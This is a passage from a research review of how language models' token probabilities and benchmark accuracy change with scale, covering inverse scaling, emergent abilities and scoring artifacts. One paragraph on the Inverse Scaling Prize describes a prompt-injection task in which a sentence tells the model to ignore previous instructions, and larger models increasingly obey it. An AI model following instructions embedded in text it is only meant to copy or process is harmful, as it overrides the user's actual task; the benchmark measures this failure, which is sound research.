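The kinds of words that gain most can also change from one increase in model size to the next. In Kim's results for Pythia on a varied set of texts, the 2,500 most common words account for about a sixth of the fall in mean loss from 160M to 1B, but about 70% of the fall from 1B to 6.9B. The first figure warrants caution because the 160M model may do unusually badly on some of these texts. Mean loss falls by 1.81 nats from 160M to 1B, more than four times the drop in Pythia's loss on the Pile from 410M to 12B.

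Oh and colleagues found very little difference in surprisal between very large models, and such differences may be too small to detect. With independent seed noise of 0.8 nats per token, average surprisal over a fifth of their newspaper text (about 10,000 words) should differ between runs by only 0.008 nats. Over a fifth of their shortest collection (about 550 words), it should differ by 0.034 nats. This is close to the 0.044 nats by which mean loss falls between Pythia's two largest models, 6.9B and 12B, and results vary more between runs for rare words than for common ones. The shortest collection therefore cannot reliably show whether rare words still gain more than common ones between those two models.

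## Which tokens and tasks become less probable as models grow?

Very little text becomes steadily less probable as models grow. Researchers looking for such text found that neither random noise nor wrong answers qualified, so they had to construct it from disagreements between a small model and a large one. It is easier to find tasks where the right answer becomes less probable relative to a tempting wrong one. A sustained decline of this kind is called inverse scaling, and most of the evidence for it comes from models released before 2024.

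### Searching for text that small models favor

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared six OPT models from 125M to 175B parameters. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a mean loss of 3.00 nats.

They first replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones, expecting larger models to do worse. Instead, perplexity generally fell with model size at every noise level, including 100%. They attribute this to larger models adapting better to the context. After fifty random tokens, the next is likely to be random too, so a model that spreads its probability widely does better than one that still assigns most of it to grammatical continuations. Perplexity also stayed far below the vocabulary size, which would be impossible on average if every token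 were equally likely. The random tokens therefore probably had some pattern that models could pick up, such as common tokens appearing more often.

Next they measured the probability of the wrong answers from 74 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Like the right answers, these became more probable as models grew. Both can become more probable because the listed answers are only a tiny share of what could follow the question. A wrong answer is usually still in the right language, on the right topic and in the right format, and larger models predict all three better.

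Finally, Xia and colleagues generated text using only tokens that the 125M model gave a higher probability than the 30B model did. At each step, they subtracted the 30B model's probability for every token from the 125M model's, discarded the negative results and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Suppose the 125M model gives *bad* 50%, *great* 20% and *good* 10%, while the 30B model gives them 70%, 5% and 8%. The procedure drops *bad* and, between the other two, picks *great* 88% of the time and *good* 12%.

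They generated 50 tokens this way from the first five tokens of real documents, and perplexity on the resulting text rose with model size. The procedure guarantees a rise between the 125M and 30B models, because it picks only tokens to which the 125M model assigns a higher probability than the 30B model does. But the trend also held at 1.3B, 6.7B and 13B, and in the GPT-Neo family, which EleutherAI trained on different text, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Text that the 125M model generated without the subtraction became only modestly less probable with size.

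The generated text is mostly grammatical but makes little sense. After *Fortunately, the day wasn't all*, one sample continues with *that great*. *Wasn't all that great* is a common phrase, and only *Fortunately* makes it odd here. A model that relies mainly on the last few words will give *great* a high probability, and one that takes the whole sentence into account should lower it. The 1.3B model did first one and then the other, with its perplexity on this text falling early in training and then rising. The 125M model's perplexity only fell.

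### Tokens that get worse during training

Xia and colleagues also followed 102,350 token instances from old books through the training of each model. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity across checkpoints and classed the token as rising or falling if the slope was statistically significant. A token without a clear slope counted as stagnant if its perplexity started and ended within 5% of its average. Only about 60% of tokens fit one of these categories, and the results exclude the rest, which fluctuated too much.

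At every model size, some tokens became less probable after the first tenth of training. Tokens that did so in the 1.3B model tended to become less probable and then more probable in larger models. Tokens whose probability stagnated were mostly punctuation and function words, but Xia and colleagues could not find a feature shared by the tokens that became less probable, even after checking part of speech and position in the text.

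These are trends over training, not model size, but the two may be related. When Xia and colleagues plotted the curves against overall perplexity instead of training compute, the curves for different model sizes mostly overlapped. A large model partway through training therefore makes predictions similar to those of a smaller, fully trained one. If this held for every token, a token whose prediction worsens and then recovers as a large model trains would show the same pattern across fully trained models of increasing size.

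However, the 1.3B model departed from the shared curve on the tokens that worsened in that model. Some of that departure is expected, since tokens chosen because they got worse in one run will include some that did so by chance. The share of tokens that become steadily less probable as models grow remains unknown without the same measurement on finished models.

### After *few* and *most*

Some declines involve a word that reverses the meaning of a sentence. In 2022, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models on quantifiers, words such as *most* and *few*. They put two *most*-type and two *few*-type quantifiers before each of 120 phrases, such as *postmen carry*, and ended each sentence with either a typical word (*mail*) or an atypical one (*oil*), making 960 in total. To pass, a model had to make *mail* more probable than *oil* after *most postmen carry* and less probable after *few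 postmen carry*. Larger models passed more often with *most*-type quantifiers and less often with *few*-type ones.

In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2023) reanalyzed the same log-probabilities, from models with 125M to 175B parameters. When Gupta left out the quantifier, the curves looked almost identical. The test had mostly measured how strongly models associate postmen with mail, and that association grows with model size. The expected answer is also doubtful, because a writer who begins a sentence with *few postmen carry* is unlikely to finish it with *oil*.

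Gupta's alternative keeps the last word fixed and changes the quantifier. *Mail* should be more probable after *most* than after *few*, and the reverse should hold for *oil*. Larger models did better on this measure, but the best score was only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gupta found a new decline by comparing each phrase with and without its quantifier. Adding *most* to *postmen carry* should make *mail* more probable and *oil* less probable, but larger models showed this effect less often. This is weak evidence of a failure, because *postmen carry mail* already means much the same as *most postmen carry mail*, so there is little reason for the probabilities to change.

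The original finding therefore does not show that larger models understand *few* less well, or that any log-probability fell. Both analyses count how often one probability exceeds another, so *mail* and *oil* could both become more probable after *few* while the score fell.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The largest collection of tasks on which performance falls as models grow comes from a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. People who checked samples of the winning tasks agreed with at least 98% of the intended answers, so wrong labels cannot explain the results. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the tasks by four possible causes.

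In some tasks, the prompt conflicts with something the model has memorized. In one Memo Trap item, the model must end a quote with *heavy*, but the quote begins *Absence makes the heart grow*, which usually ends in *fonder*. In most model families, larger models chose the requested ending less often. In Resisting Correction, the model must exactly copy a sentence that contains a small change, such as a spelling mistake or one altered word in a famous quotation. Small models typically copied the change, while larger ones more often restored the usual wording.

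Another possible cause is imitation of human mistakes. The Modus Tollens task gives two statements, that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John does not have a dog. The question is whether it follows that John does not have a pet. It does, but people often get this form of argument wrong, so the training text may contain many such errors. In most model families, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as models grew. However, the correct answer to every item was *Yes*, so a small model that always favoured *Yes* would have scored perfectly without any logic. A modest shift towards *No* in larger models could have caused the whole drop.

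Performance also declined with scale when a task contained an easier one. NeQA adds *not* to ordinary questions, as in *A beagle is not a type of* followed by a choice between *dog* and *pigeon*. Small models scored at about chance level. In many families, scores fell below chance once training exceeded roughly 10²² operations, apparently because the models had learned to answer the question as if the *not* were absent.

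The remaining cause is a misleading pattern in the prompt's examples. The Hindsight Neglect prompt contains ten bets in which the good ones won and the bad ones lost, each followed by a question about whether taking the bet was the right decision. In the final item, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the answer is *no*, but larger models increasingly judged the bet by its outcome.

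For ten of the eleven tasks, the contest's scoring used only the listed answers and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. An answer's rescaled probability can fall even as its log-probability rises. Suppose a small model gives *heavy* and *fonder* 0.1% each, and a large one gives them 1% and 90%. The log-probability of *heavy* rises by 2.3 nats, but its rescaled probability falls from 50% to about 1%. Given what Xia and colleagues found for wrong answers, this may well have happened in some of the tasks.

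Prompt Injection is the exception, and the contest's clearest case of a correct continuation becoming less probable, because it used the loss on that continuation without rescaling. The model has to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying any instructions in them. In one item, the last sentence is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves, so the next word should be *Ignore*. The loss fell until about 10²¹ training operations and then rose in every family tested. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models first learned to copy the pattern and later became capable enough to follow the new instruction.

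### The same tasks within one family

Michaelov and Bergen (2023, *Emergent Inabilities?*) tested which declines appear in models trained the same way. They ran the other ten contest tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models favor true statements over popular misconceptions, on all eight Pythia sizes at eight stages of training each. Accuracy fell with size on both versions of TruthfulQA and on three of the ten contest tasks: Memo Trap, Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression, which asks the model to break a repeating sequence. On all five, larger models also lost more accuracy as training went on.

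Six tasks had no clear trend with model size, and accuracy on Resisting Correction rose. The statistical tests treat 64 results from eight training runs as independent, so they overstate how certain the weaker trends are. The trends for Memo Trap and TruthfulQA are probably strong enough to hold anyway.

Pythia stops at 12B, and some of the declines reverse in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM family, from 1B to 540B parameters. Performance still declined across the whole range on only four of the eleven tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and improved on one. The table adds the results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without publishing its size.

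| Task | Pythia, 70M to 12B | PaLM, 1B to 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Falls | U-shaped | Below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Rises | U-shaped | – |
| Redefine | No clear trend | Falls | – |
| Prompt Injection | – | Falls | – |
| Modus Tollens | No clear trend | U-shaped | Near perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Falls | Falls | Mixed |
| NeQA | No clear trend | U-shaped | – |
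| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | No clear trend | U-shaped | – |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful information) | No clear trend | Falls | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Falls | U-shaped | Good |
| Repetitive Algebra | No clear trend | Rises | Near perfect |

Only Pattern Match Suppression falls throughout both families. Pythia may be too small for some of the other declines to begin, since NeQA performance fell below chance in many families only at a level of training compute that the largest Pythia model barely reaches.

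The U-shaped curves are based on only four PaLM sizes, and Wei and colleagues trained the smallest model specially, on 40 billion tokens. Performance also often recovered only partly, and on Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest.

Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the U shape. Small models can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, so they perform at about chance. Medium-sized models learn the easier task and give its answer high probability. Large models learn the real task. This explanation fits NeQA, where models could learn to process *not* after they learn what a beagle is. It is less convincing for Memo Trap, because larger models also memorize the famous ending better, which could offset their improvement on the real task at any size.

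PaLM's performance on four tasks still declined with model size. Adding one solved example to the prompt made those trends flat or U-shaped. The largest model also did better on all four tasks, so some of its errors probably came from misidentifying the task.

### What newer models do

The contest's original models are now several generations old. Newer models can write out their reasoning before answering, so the answer no longer has to be the next token. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave the contest's tasks to reasoning models and found that longer reasoning did little to reduce accuracy. That is encouraging, but it does not show how accuracy changes with model size, or what probability a model would give to the answer without any reasoning.

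Two studies from 2026 look more directly at the conflict Redefine was designed to test, between an instruction and a word's usual meaning. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, researchers told a model that *letter* means *mouse* and then asked it to complete *The cat chased the tiny gray*. At least in this simple case, the instruction clearly outweighed the usual meaning, as the probability of *letter* rose from 0% to 59% and that of *mouse* fell from 18% to 2%.

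*Code over Words* (2026) compares two sizes of Llama 3 on games whose rules contradict what words normally mean. When the rules were in ordinary language, the 70B model kept to the usual meanings more than the 8B model did, scoring −0.18 on a measure of difference in probability. With the same rules written as value assignments in code, the 70B model scored +0.29 and the trend with size reversed. The preference for familiar meanings can therefore still grow with size, but rewording the prompt can be enough to remove it. Two sizes are too few to show whether either trend is steady.

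Ordinary test questions can also favor small models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, a 2026 study of 31 models from 0.5B to 405B parameters, found that small models did better than large ones on 7.7% of 1,485 problems. Asking for short answers raised the large models' accuracy on those problems by 26.3 percentage points and reduced the gap between small and large models from 44.2 points to 14.8. Some of that reduction could be chance, because the researchers selected the problems for their unusually large gap. But if long answers caused many of the mistakes, the large models' lower accuracy is weak evidence that they give the right answer a lower probability at the start of a reply.

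### Do easy and hard questions move in opposite directions?

A flat average can conceal declines on some questions and gains on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this for six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. They ranked the questions by how well models below a certain level of training compute did on them, and scored each answer as

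score = −(1 − s)²,

where s is the right option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. A score of 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible.

On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose as training compute increased. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again. These changes roughly canceled out until the models were large enough to improve on both groups of questions, which could explain why average performance stays flat and then climbs. Three other tests, including the ARC science questions, did not show these patterns, and scores on them mostly improved steadily or stayed flat.

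The curves pool 56 models from many families, so they mix the effect of size with differences in training text and recipe. For a single family, Wu and Lo give only twelve example questions, with results from Pythia 70M, 160M and 1B. On an easy question about what is made from cacao seeds, the share for *chocolate* rises from 37% at 70M to 71% at 160M, then falls to 32% at 1B. Wu and Lo chose all twelve questions to illustrate the two patterns, so we can't tell from them how common the patterns are in Pythia.

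The published figures also appear to have a rounding problem. In all twelve examples, the log-probabilities that Pythia 70M gives to the four options differ by almost exactly whole nats, and those from Pythia 160M differ by multiples of half a nat. Wu and Lo ran the models in a 16-bit format that rounds numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 to the nearest whole number, and numbers between 512 and 1,024 to the nearest half. If a model adds a constant that large to all its logits, the softmax should cancel it, but rounding will already have erased small differences between the options. The difference between two options could then be off by up to 1 nat in the 70M model, which is enough to account for much of the apparent change between sizes in several examples.

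The method of sorting questions could also produce opposite curves even if the models were only guessing. Suppose small and large models give each of four options 25%, while medium-sized ones give 70% to a random option and 10% to each of the others. The right answer gets 25% on average at every size. But the method will class questions as easy if the medium-sized models happened to favor the right answer, and as hard if they didn't. As model size increases, the right answer's probability then goes from 25% to 70% and back on the easy questions, and from 25% to 10% and back on the hard ones.

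The Pythia examples fit this pattern: in ten of the twelve, the 160M model gives its most probable option a larger share than either of the other sizes does. A good check would be to rank the questions with one set of models and plot the scores of another. If the curves still moved in opposite directions, chance guesses by individual models could not explain them.

The declines also disappeared on two of the three tests, one of arithmetic and one of Persian, for which Wu and Lo examined the right option's probability without rescaling. On hard questions, this score stayed close to −1 because the right answer had almost no probability at any model size. A fall from one in a thousand to one in a million would hardly change the score, but it would lower the log-probability by 6.9 nats. The score therefore can't settle whether the right answer became less probable. So far, there is little evidence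 that easy and hard questions regularly show opposite trends within any single family.

### When a decline is correct

A fluent but wrong continuation should become less probable as a model improves. For example, few people would write *that great* after *Fortunately, the day wasn't all*. As the model uses more of the sentence, probability shifts from such continuations to endings that fit.

Other declines occur when models learn the patterns of ordinary text well and apply them where they don't fit. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), the prompt swaps the names of Python's `print` and `len` functions, so the correct code has the two names in the reverse of their usual order. Large models favored the usual order, which is almost always right in real programs but wrong after the swap. Training does little to correct such mistakes because programmers rarely make these swaps.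 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly suggests that inverse scaling may occur when the wrong answer is more probable under the training objective.

TruthfulQA falls between these cases. If people often answer a question with a misconception, a model that makes the misconception more probable may be predicting text correctly, even though its answer is false. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the model is meant to predict what people write or to answer questions.

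Researchers could test whether a decline is correct for ordinary text. In text held out from training, they could collect the places where a larger Pythia model gives some candidate token less probability than a smaller one does, and count how often that token actually comes next. If the frequency is closer to the larger model's average probability than to the smaller model's, the decline was correct on the whole. They could repeat the count for contexts that contain words such as *not* or *few*, where a larger model might be better on average but still wrong in a particular way. The contest's prompts are too artificial for this test, because no natural body of text exists in which to count what people write next.

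## Why can accuracy jump when the right answer's log-probability moves smoothly?

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, so it can jump while the right answer's log-probability rises steadily. A model gets no credit on an exact-match test until every token is correct, and none on a multiple-choice question until it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. Neither rule fully explains why many questions on the same test change from wrong to right at about the same model size.

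### Rising log-probability under flat accuracy

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13B parameters. Google's LaMDA models also improved sharply, at 68B.

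"Beyond the Imitation Game", the paper that introduced BIG-Bench, reported that the log-probability of the right answer can improve smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumps. Wei and colleagues later confirmed this with LaMDA on six such tasks, three that required a written answer, such as unscrambling a word, and three that were multiple choice. Scores stayed near chance up to roughly 10²² training operations, but the loss on the right answer fell over the same range on all six tasks.

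For the three multiple-choice tasks, they also plotted the average log-probability of the wrong answers. It rose along with the average for the right answers, as Xia and colleagues found for OPT. The two averages separated only as accuracy began to climb.

The average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options can both rise even when the probabilities of the listed options are rescaled to sum to one. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model always gives one of two options 99% and the other 1%, and its top option is right half the time. The right option's log-probability is −0.01 on half of the questions and −4.61 on the rest, for an average of −2.31. If a larger model is also right half the time but gives its top option only 60%, the right option's average is −0.71. The wrong option's average rises by the same 1.6 nats.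 A smooth rise under flat accuracy can therefore mean that models have become less overconfident without getting closer to the right answer.

### Answers that need every token right

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only for an exact match. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.80 produces the whole answer 0.80¹⁰ = 11% of the time. At 0.95 per token, the success rate is 60%. The answer's log-probability rises by only 10 × log(0.95 / 0.80) = 1.7 nats, or 0.17 nats per token.

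Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from scoring rules like this one. In their mathematical model, the loss per token, L, falls as a power law in model size. The probability of each correct token is exp(−L), so the chance of getting all k tokens right is exp(−kL). The invented family below follows this mathematical model, with L halving for every tenfold increase in size.

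| Parameters | Loss per token (nats) | Log-probability of a ten-token answer | Exact matches | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 0.80 | −8.0 | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 1B | 0.40 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 10B | 0.20 | −2.0 | 13.5% | 1.8 |
| 100B | 0.10 | −1.0 | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| 1T | 0.05 | −0.5 | 60.7% | 0.5 |

The log-probability rises most between the two smallest models, where the share of exact matches barely changes. The 100M model would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions. The test would need about 9,000 questions to have a 95% chance of showing even one success. But the number of wrong tokens falls visibly with each increase in model size.

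Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested these predictions on four GPT-3 models, from 350M to 175B parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. However, the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so results from these four models can't rule out a sudden change between those two sizes.

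Other evidence suggests that models that score zero can differ in how close they are to succeeding. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models varying amounts of help with benchmark questions. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without any. Giving a model more help had a similar effect to using a larger model.

The formula assumes every answer is equally difficult, so it can be wrong when applied to the average over a whole test. If every ten-token answer has a log-probability of −2, the success rate is 13.5%. If half have −0.1 and half have −3.9, the average is still −2 but the success rate is 46%. The mean log-probability of the right answers therefore doesn't determine accuracy, even on a test that isn't multiple choice.

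Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. One was exact match, and the other was whether the right option had the highest probability. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric, since the most common metrics will tend to have the most jumps anyway.

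Partial credit does not always remove a jump. On three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues still saw sudden improvement with measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference answer. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in simulations that those two measures also respond sharply to small changes in the error rate per token. It is harder to dismiss the loss curve on the same three tasks, which had an "elbow" at the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. The log-probability of the answer improved throughout, but its rate of improvement also changed.

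### One option overtaking another

The score on a multiple-choice question can jump from 0 to 1 even if the answer is a single token and the log-probabilities change smoothly. Suppose that, from one model to the next, the right option's log-probability rises from −3.0 to −2.5 and the wrong option's from −2.8 to −2.6. The right option goes from 0.2 nats behind to 0.1 ahead, so the model's answer changes from wrong to right. If both log-probabilities change linearly between the two sizes, the answer changes two thirds of the way along.

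Rescaling the two options to sum to one gives a less dramatic result. The right option's share is

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead)),

where the lead is the right option's log-probability minus the wrong one's. In the example, the share rises from 45% to 52.5%. With more than two options, the right one has to overtake the strongest of the others.

Average accuracy on a test jumps only if many questions flip from wrong to right within a narrow range of model sizes. Suppose that, on a test with two options per question, the right answer's lead in log-probability over the wrong one is normally distributed across questions, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. If the average lead is zero, the model gets half of the questions right. To get 84% right, it needs an average lead of 1 nat. If the average lead grows slowly with model size, so does accuracy.

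This limits how much the scoring rule can explain in the LaMDA results. While right and wrong answers gained log-probability together, the right answer's average lead hardly changed, so accuracy stayed flat. Accuracy then rose because the lead began to grow. Scoring by accuracy hides the shared gain, but it doesn't cause the separation, which is visible in the log-probabilities. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot explain the jump or predict where it will happen. One possible explanation, based on the quanta model described earlier, is that many questions depend on the same skill and models learn it at about the same size.

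### Jumps under continuous measures

If scoring were the whole explanation, jumps should disappear with a measure that reflects small changes in probability, such as the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal one, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used this score.

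But the Brier score also improves when a model that does no better than chance becomes less confident. If such a model puts all its probability on a random one of four options, it averages 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, it scores 0.75. Part of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have come from this effect.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some jumps are real. They trained models from 300M to 32B parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. On the MMLU exam questions, the Chinese exam set C-Eval and two sets of mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until the mean loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right answer showed the same threshold as accuracy. They found that the Brier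 score improved before the threshold, but caution that this does not necessarily mean better performance on the task.

The other eight datasets had no threshold. Performance on RACE, a reading test, improved from the start. RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice questions, example questions in the prompt and accuracy as the score, so the difference must come from the tasks. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder. Wu and Lo likewise found that performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic still rose sharply under their continuous score, while performance on a set of questions in Persian became smooth.

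The threshold depends on the mean loss, not directly on model size. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss. In a family whose models all train on the same amount of text, larger models have lower losses, so a threshold in loss appears as a threshold in size.

The format of the prompt may affect whether the right answer's log-probability looks smooth. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), listing the options in the prompt and showing one solved example can put nearly 100% of a model's probability on those options. Then the right option can gain probability only by taking it from the wrong ones, and its log-probability can no longer rise just because the model has learned what an answer looks like. Moving probability onto the listed options improves accuracy only if enough of it goes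 to the right one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that language models may have emergent abilities and that their criticism applies to some earlier claims. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully ruled out emergence. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a sudden rise in exact matches matters to a user even when accuracy on each digit has improved gradually.

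### From log-probability to accuracy, question by question

Researchers still disagree about how regularly accuracy changes with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that reversals, sudden jumps and curves with no trend are all common, and that accuracy follows no predictable law in most cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which performance improves steadily, levels off or gets worse. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a simple formula accurately relates benchmark accuracy to training compute. These results are compatible if predictability depends on the task and the models, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* warns that a regular trend in one setting may not appear in another.

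The most detailed study of where the regularity disappears is by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they followed the steps that turn a log-probability into a score:

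1. Take the log-probability of the right answer, with every possible token in the vocabulary competing for probability.
2. Exponentiate it to get a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options to get the right answer's share.
4. Convert the shares into accuracy, which is 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise, or into a Brier score.

At each stage, they calculated the correlation between each question's score and the models' training compute. The distribution of these correlations shows how consistently the scores on individual questions change with compute. The table gives the approximate results for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, using Spearman's rank correlation.

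| Score for each question | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | 90% |
| Probability of the right answer | 90% |
| Right answer's share among the options | 40% |
| Brier score | Little or no change from the share |
| Accuracy | Lower again |

Exponentiating has no effect because it doesn't change the order of the models. The large loss comes from dividing by the total probability of the options, which is the first step that involves the wrong answers.

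Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with three kinds of correlation and four ways of summarizing each distribution. Across the benchmarks and model families, the correlations were in the expected order, highest for log-probability and lowest for accuracy, in at least 82% of cases.

Part of the final drop occurs because accuracy on a single question has only two values, right or wrong. Suppose the eight smallest of nine models get a question wrong and the largest gets it right. Accuracy never falls as size increases, but its rank correlation with size is only 0.55, because eight of the nine scores are tied. A single switch from wrong to right gives a correlation above 0.75 only if at least three models fall on each side of it. A low correlation for accuracy is therefore weak evidence of an irregular trend. This problem doesn't affect the drop from 90% to 40%, because shares are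 continuous.

### How wrong answers obscure the trend

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the probability of the wrong options. If the right option has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has all of the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. The right answer's log-probability is −0.92 in both cases.

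They found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute increases. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. The rise in the right answer's probability is therefore a poor guide to how far it is ahead of the wrong ones.

An invented example shows why the right option's share of the probability can be much noisier than its log-probability when both options gain together. Suppose each step to a larger model adds 0.55 nats to the right option's log-probability and 0.50 to the only wrong option's, and every value has independent seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The right option's log-probability then falls at about 3% of steps. Its share depends on its lead over the wrong option, which grows by only 0.05 nats per step. Comparing that lead between two models involves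 four noisy values, so it shrinks at 45% of steps. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes the gain they have in common but combines their independent noise. Real noise may partly cancel too, if a training run that produces a model that is weak on a topic lowers all the options together.

Some changes in the probabilities of wrong answers are systematic. Wu and Lo cite an MMLU question that asks where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with fewer than about 3 × 10²² operations gave the right option, *cold to hot without external energy*, an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to *hot to cold without external energy*, which would be correct if the question had no negation. As in the NeQA task described earlier, a model that learns the topic before it learns to handle negation could favor the wrong option even as both options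 become more probable.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers do not average out over a benchmark, because accuracy depends on which wrong option gains probability and whether it can overtake the right one. Their argument is convincing for systematic changes, such as the one in the heat question, but random flips largely cancel, as they did in the BERT experiments described earlier.

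Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, separately for each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is possible because the probabilities of right and wrong answers are correlated, but they did not try it. Forecasts built on answer log-probabilities have the same problem.

### How much the ARC result reveals about model size

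The 90% figure is some of the best evidence that log-probabilities change in a consistent direction on individual questions, but it measures the effect of compute, not size alone. The five families provide six series of models, and only two vary the number of parameters. One is a set of nine fully trained Pythia models from 14M to 12B, and the other is the seven Cerebras-GPT models, whose training text grows with their size. Each of the other four follows a single model through training.

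Series of checkpoints that start early in training can also make a high correlation easier to reach, because almost any sensible answer becomes more probable once a model has learned some English. The Pythia 12B series begins after 2 million tokens, about one training step, and the series for LLM360's Amber model begins before any training. However, Schaeffer and colleagues report roughly 90% for every family on ARC Challenge, so the result does not depend on these series. The nine Pythia models are the cleanest test of size.

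Even among those nine, a correlation above 0.75 allows many reversals. If four separate pairs of neighboring models swap places, four of the eight steps reverse and the correlation is still 0.93. If the 12B model instead did worse than the four sizes just below it, the correlation would be 0.83. Nine values in random order would exceed 0.75 only 1% or 2% of the time, so there is clearly an upward trend on most questions, but a trend is a much weaker property than monotonicity or smoothness.

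Answers on these benchmarks also often contain several tokens, and an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Summing smooths the curve as averaging does, so the share of single-token instances with a correlation above 0.75 could be well below 90%.

Some of the one in ten questions that fall below the threshold may have a rising trend that is too small to detect. Earlier comparisons suggest that two runs of the same size typically differ by about 0.8 nats on a token. With that much noise, the log-probability of a one-token answer would have to rise by about 2 nats, in equal steps, over the nine Pythia sizes for its expected correlation to reach 0.75. A true rise of 0.8 nats would give a correlation of only about 0.4.

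Others may involve a real decline, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model knows less. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. If the listed answer is *computer* and a larger model shifts probability to *PC*, the log-probability of *computer* can fall even as the total probability of the two wordings rises. Training several models at each size would show which declines are repeatable, and adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings would show how many of those come only from a change in wording.

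## Do logits move in a straight line with the logarithm of model size?

Logits probably don't move in a straight line with the logarithm of model size across a whole model family, although a straight line may be a fair approximation for many tokens over a short range of sizes. The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which generates text by subtracting a small model's logits from a large one's. If logits changed linearly with the logarithm of model size, this subtraction would produce the logits of a much larger model that nobody has trained. The method often improves a model's answers, but straight-line logits would rule out some of the token curves described earlier, and the few available comparisons with real larger models give the idea little support.

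### Subtracting a small model from a large one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that large models make some of the same mistakes as small ones, such as repeating themselves, but make them less often. If a small model also favors a token, that token may be one of those mistakes. They therefore scored each token by the difference between the two models:

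score(w) = log p_large(w) − log p_small(w).

The small model was usually the smallest in the same family, for example OPT 125M alongside OPT 13B.

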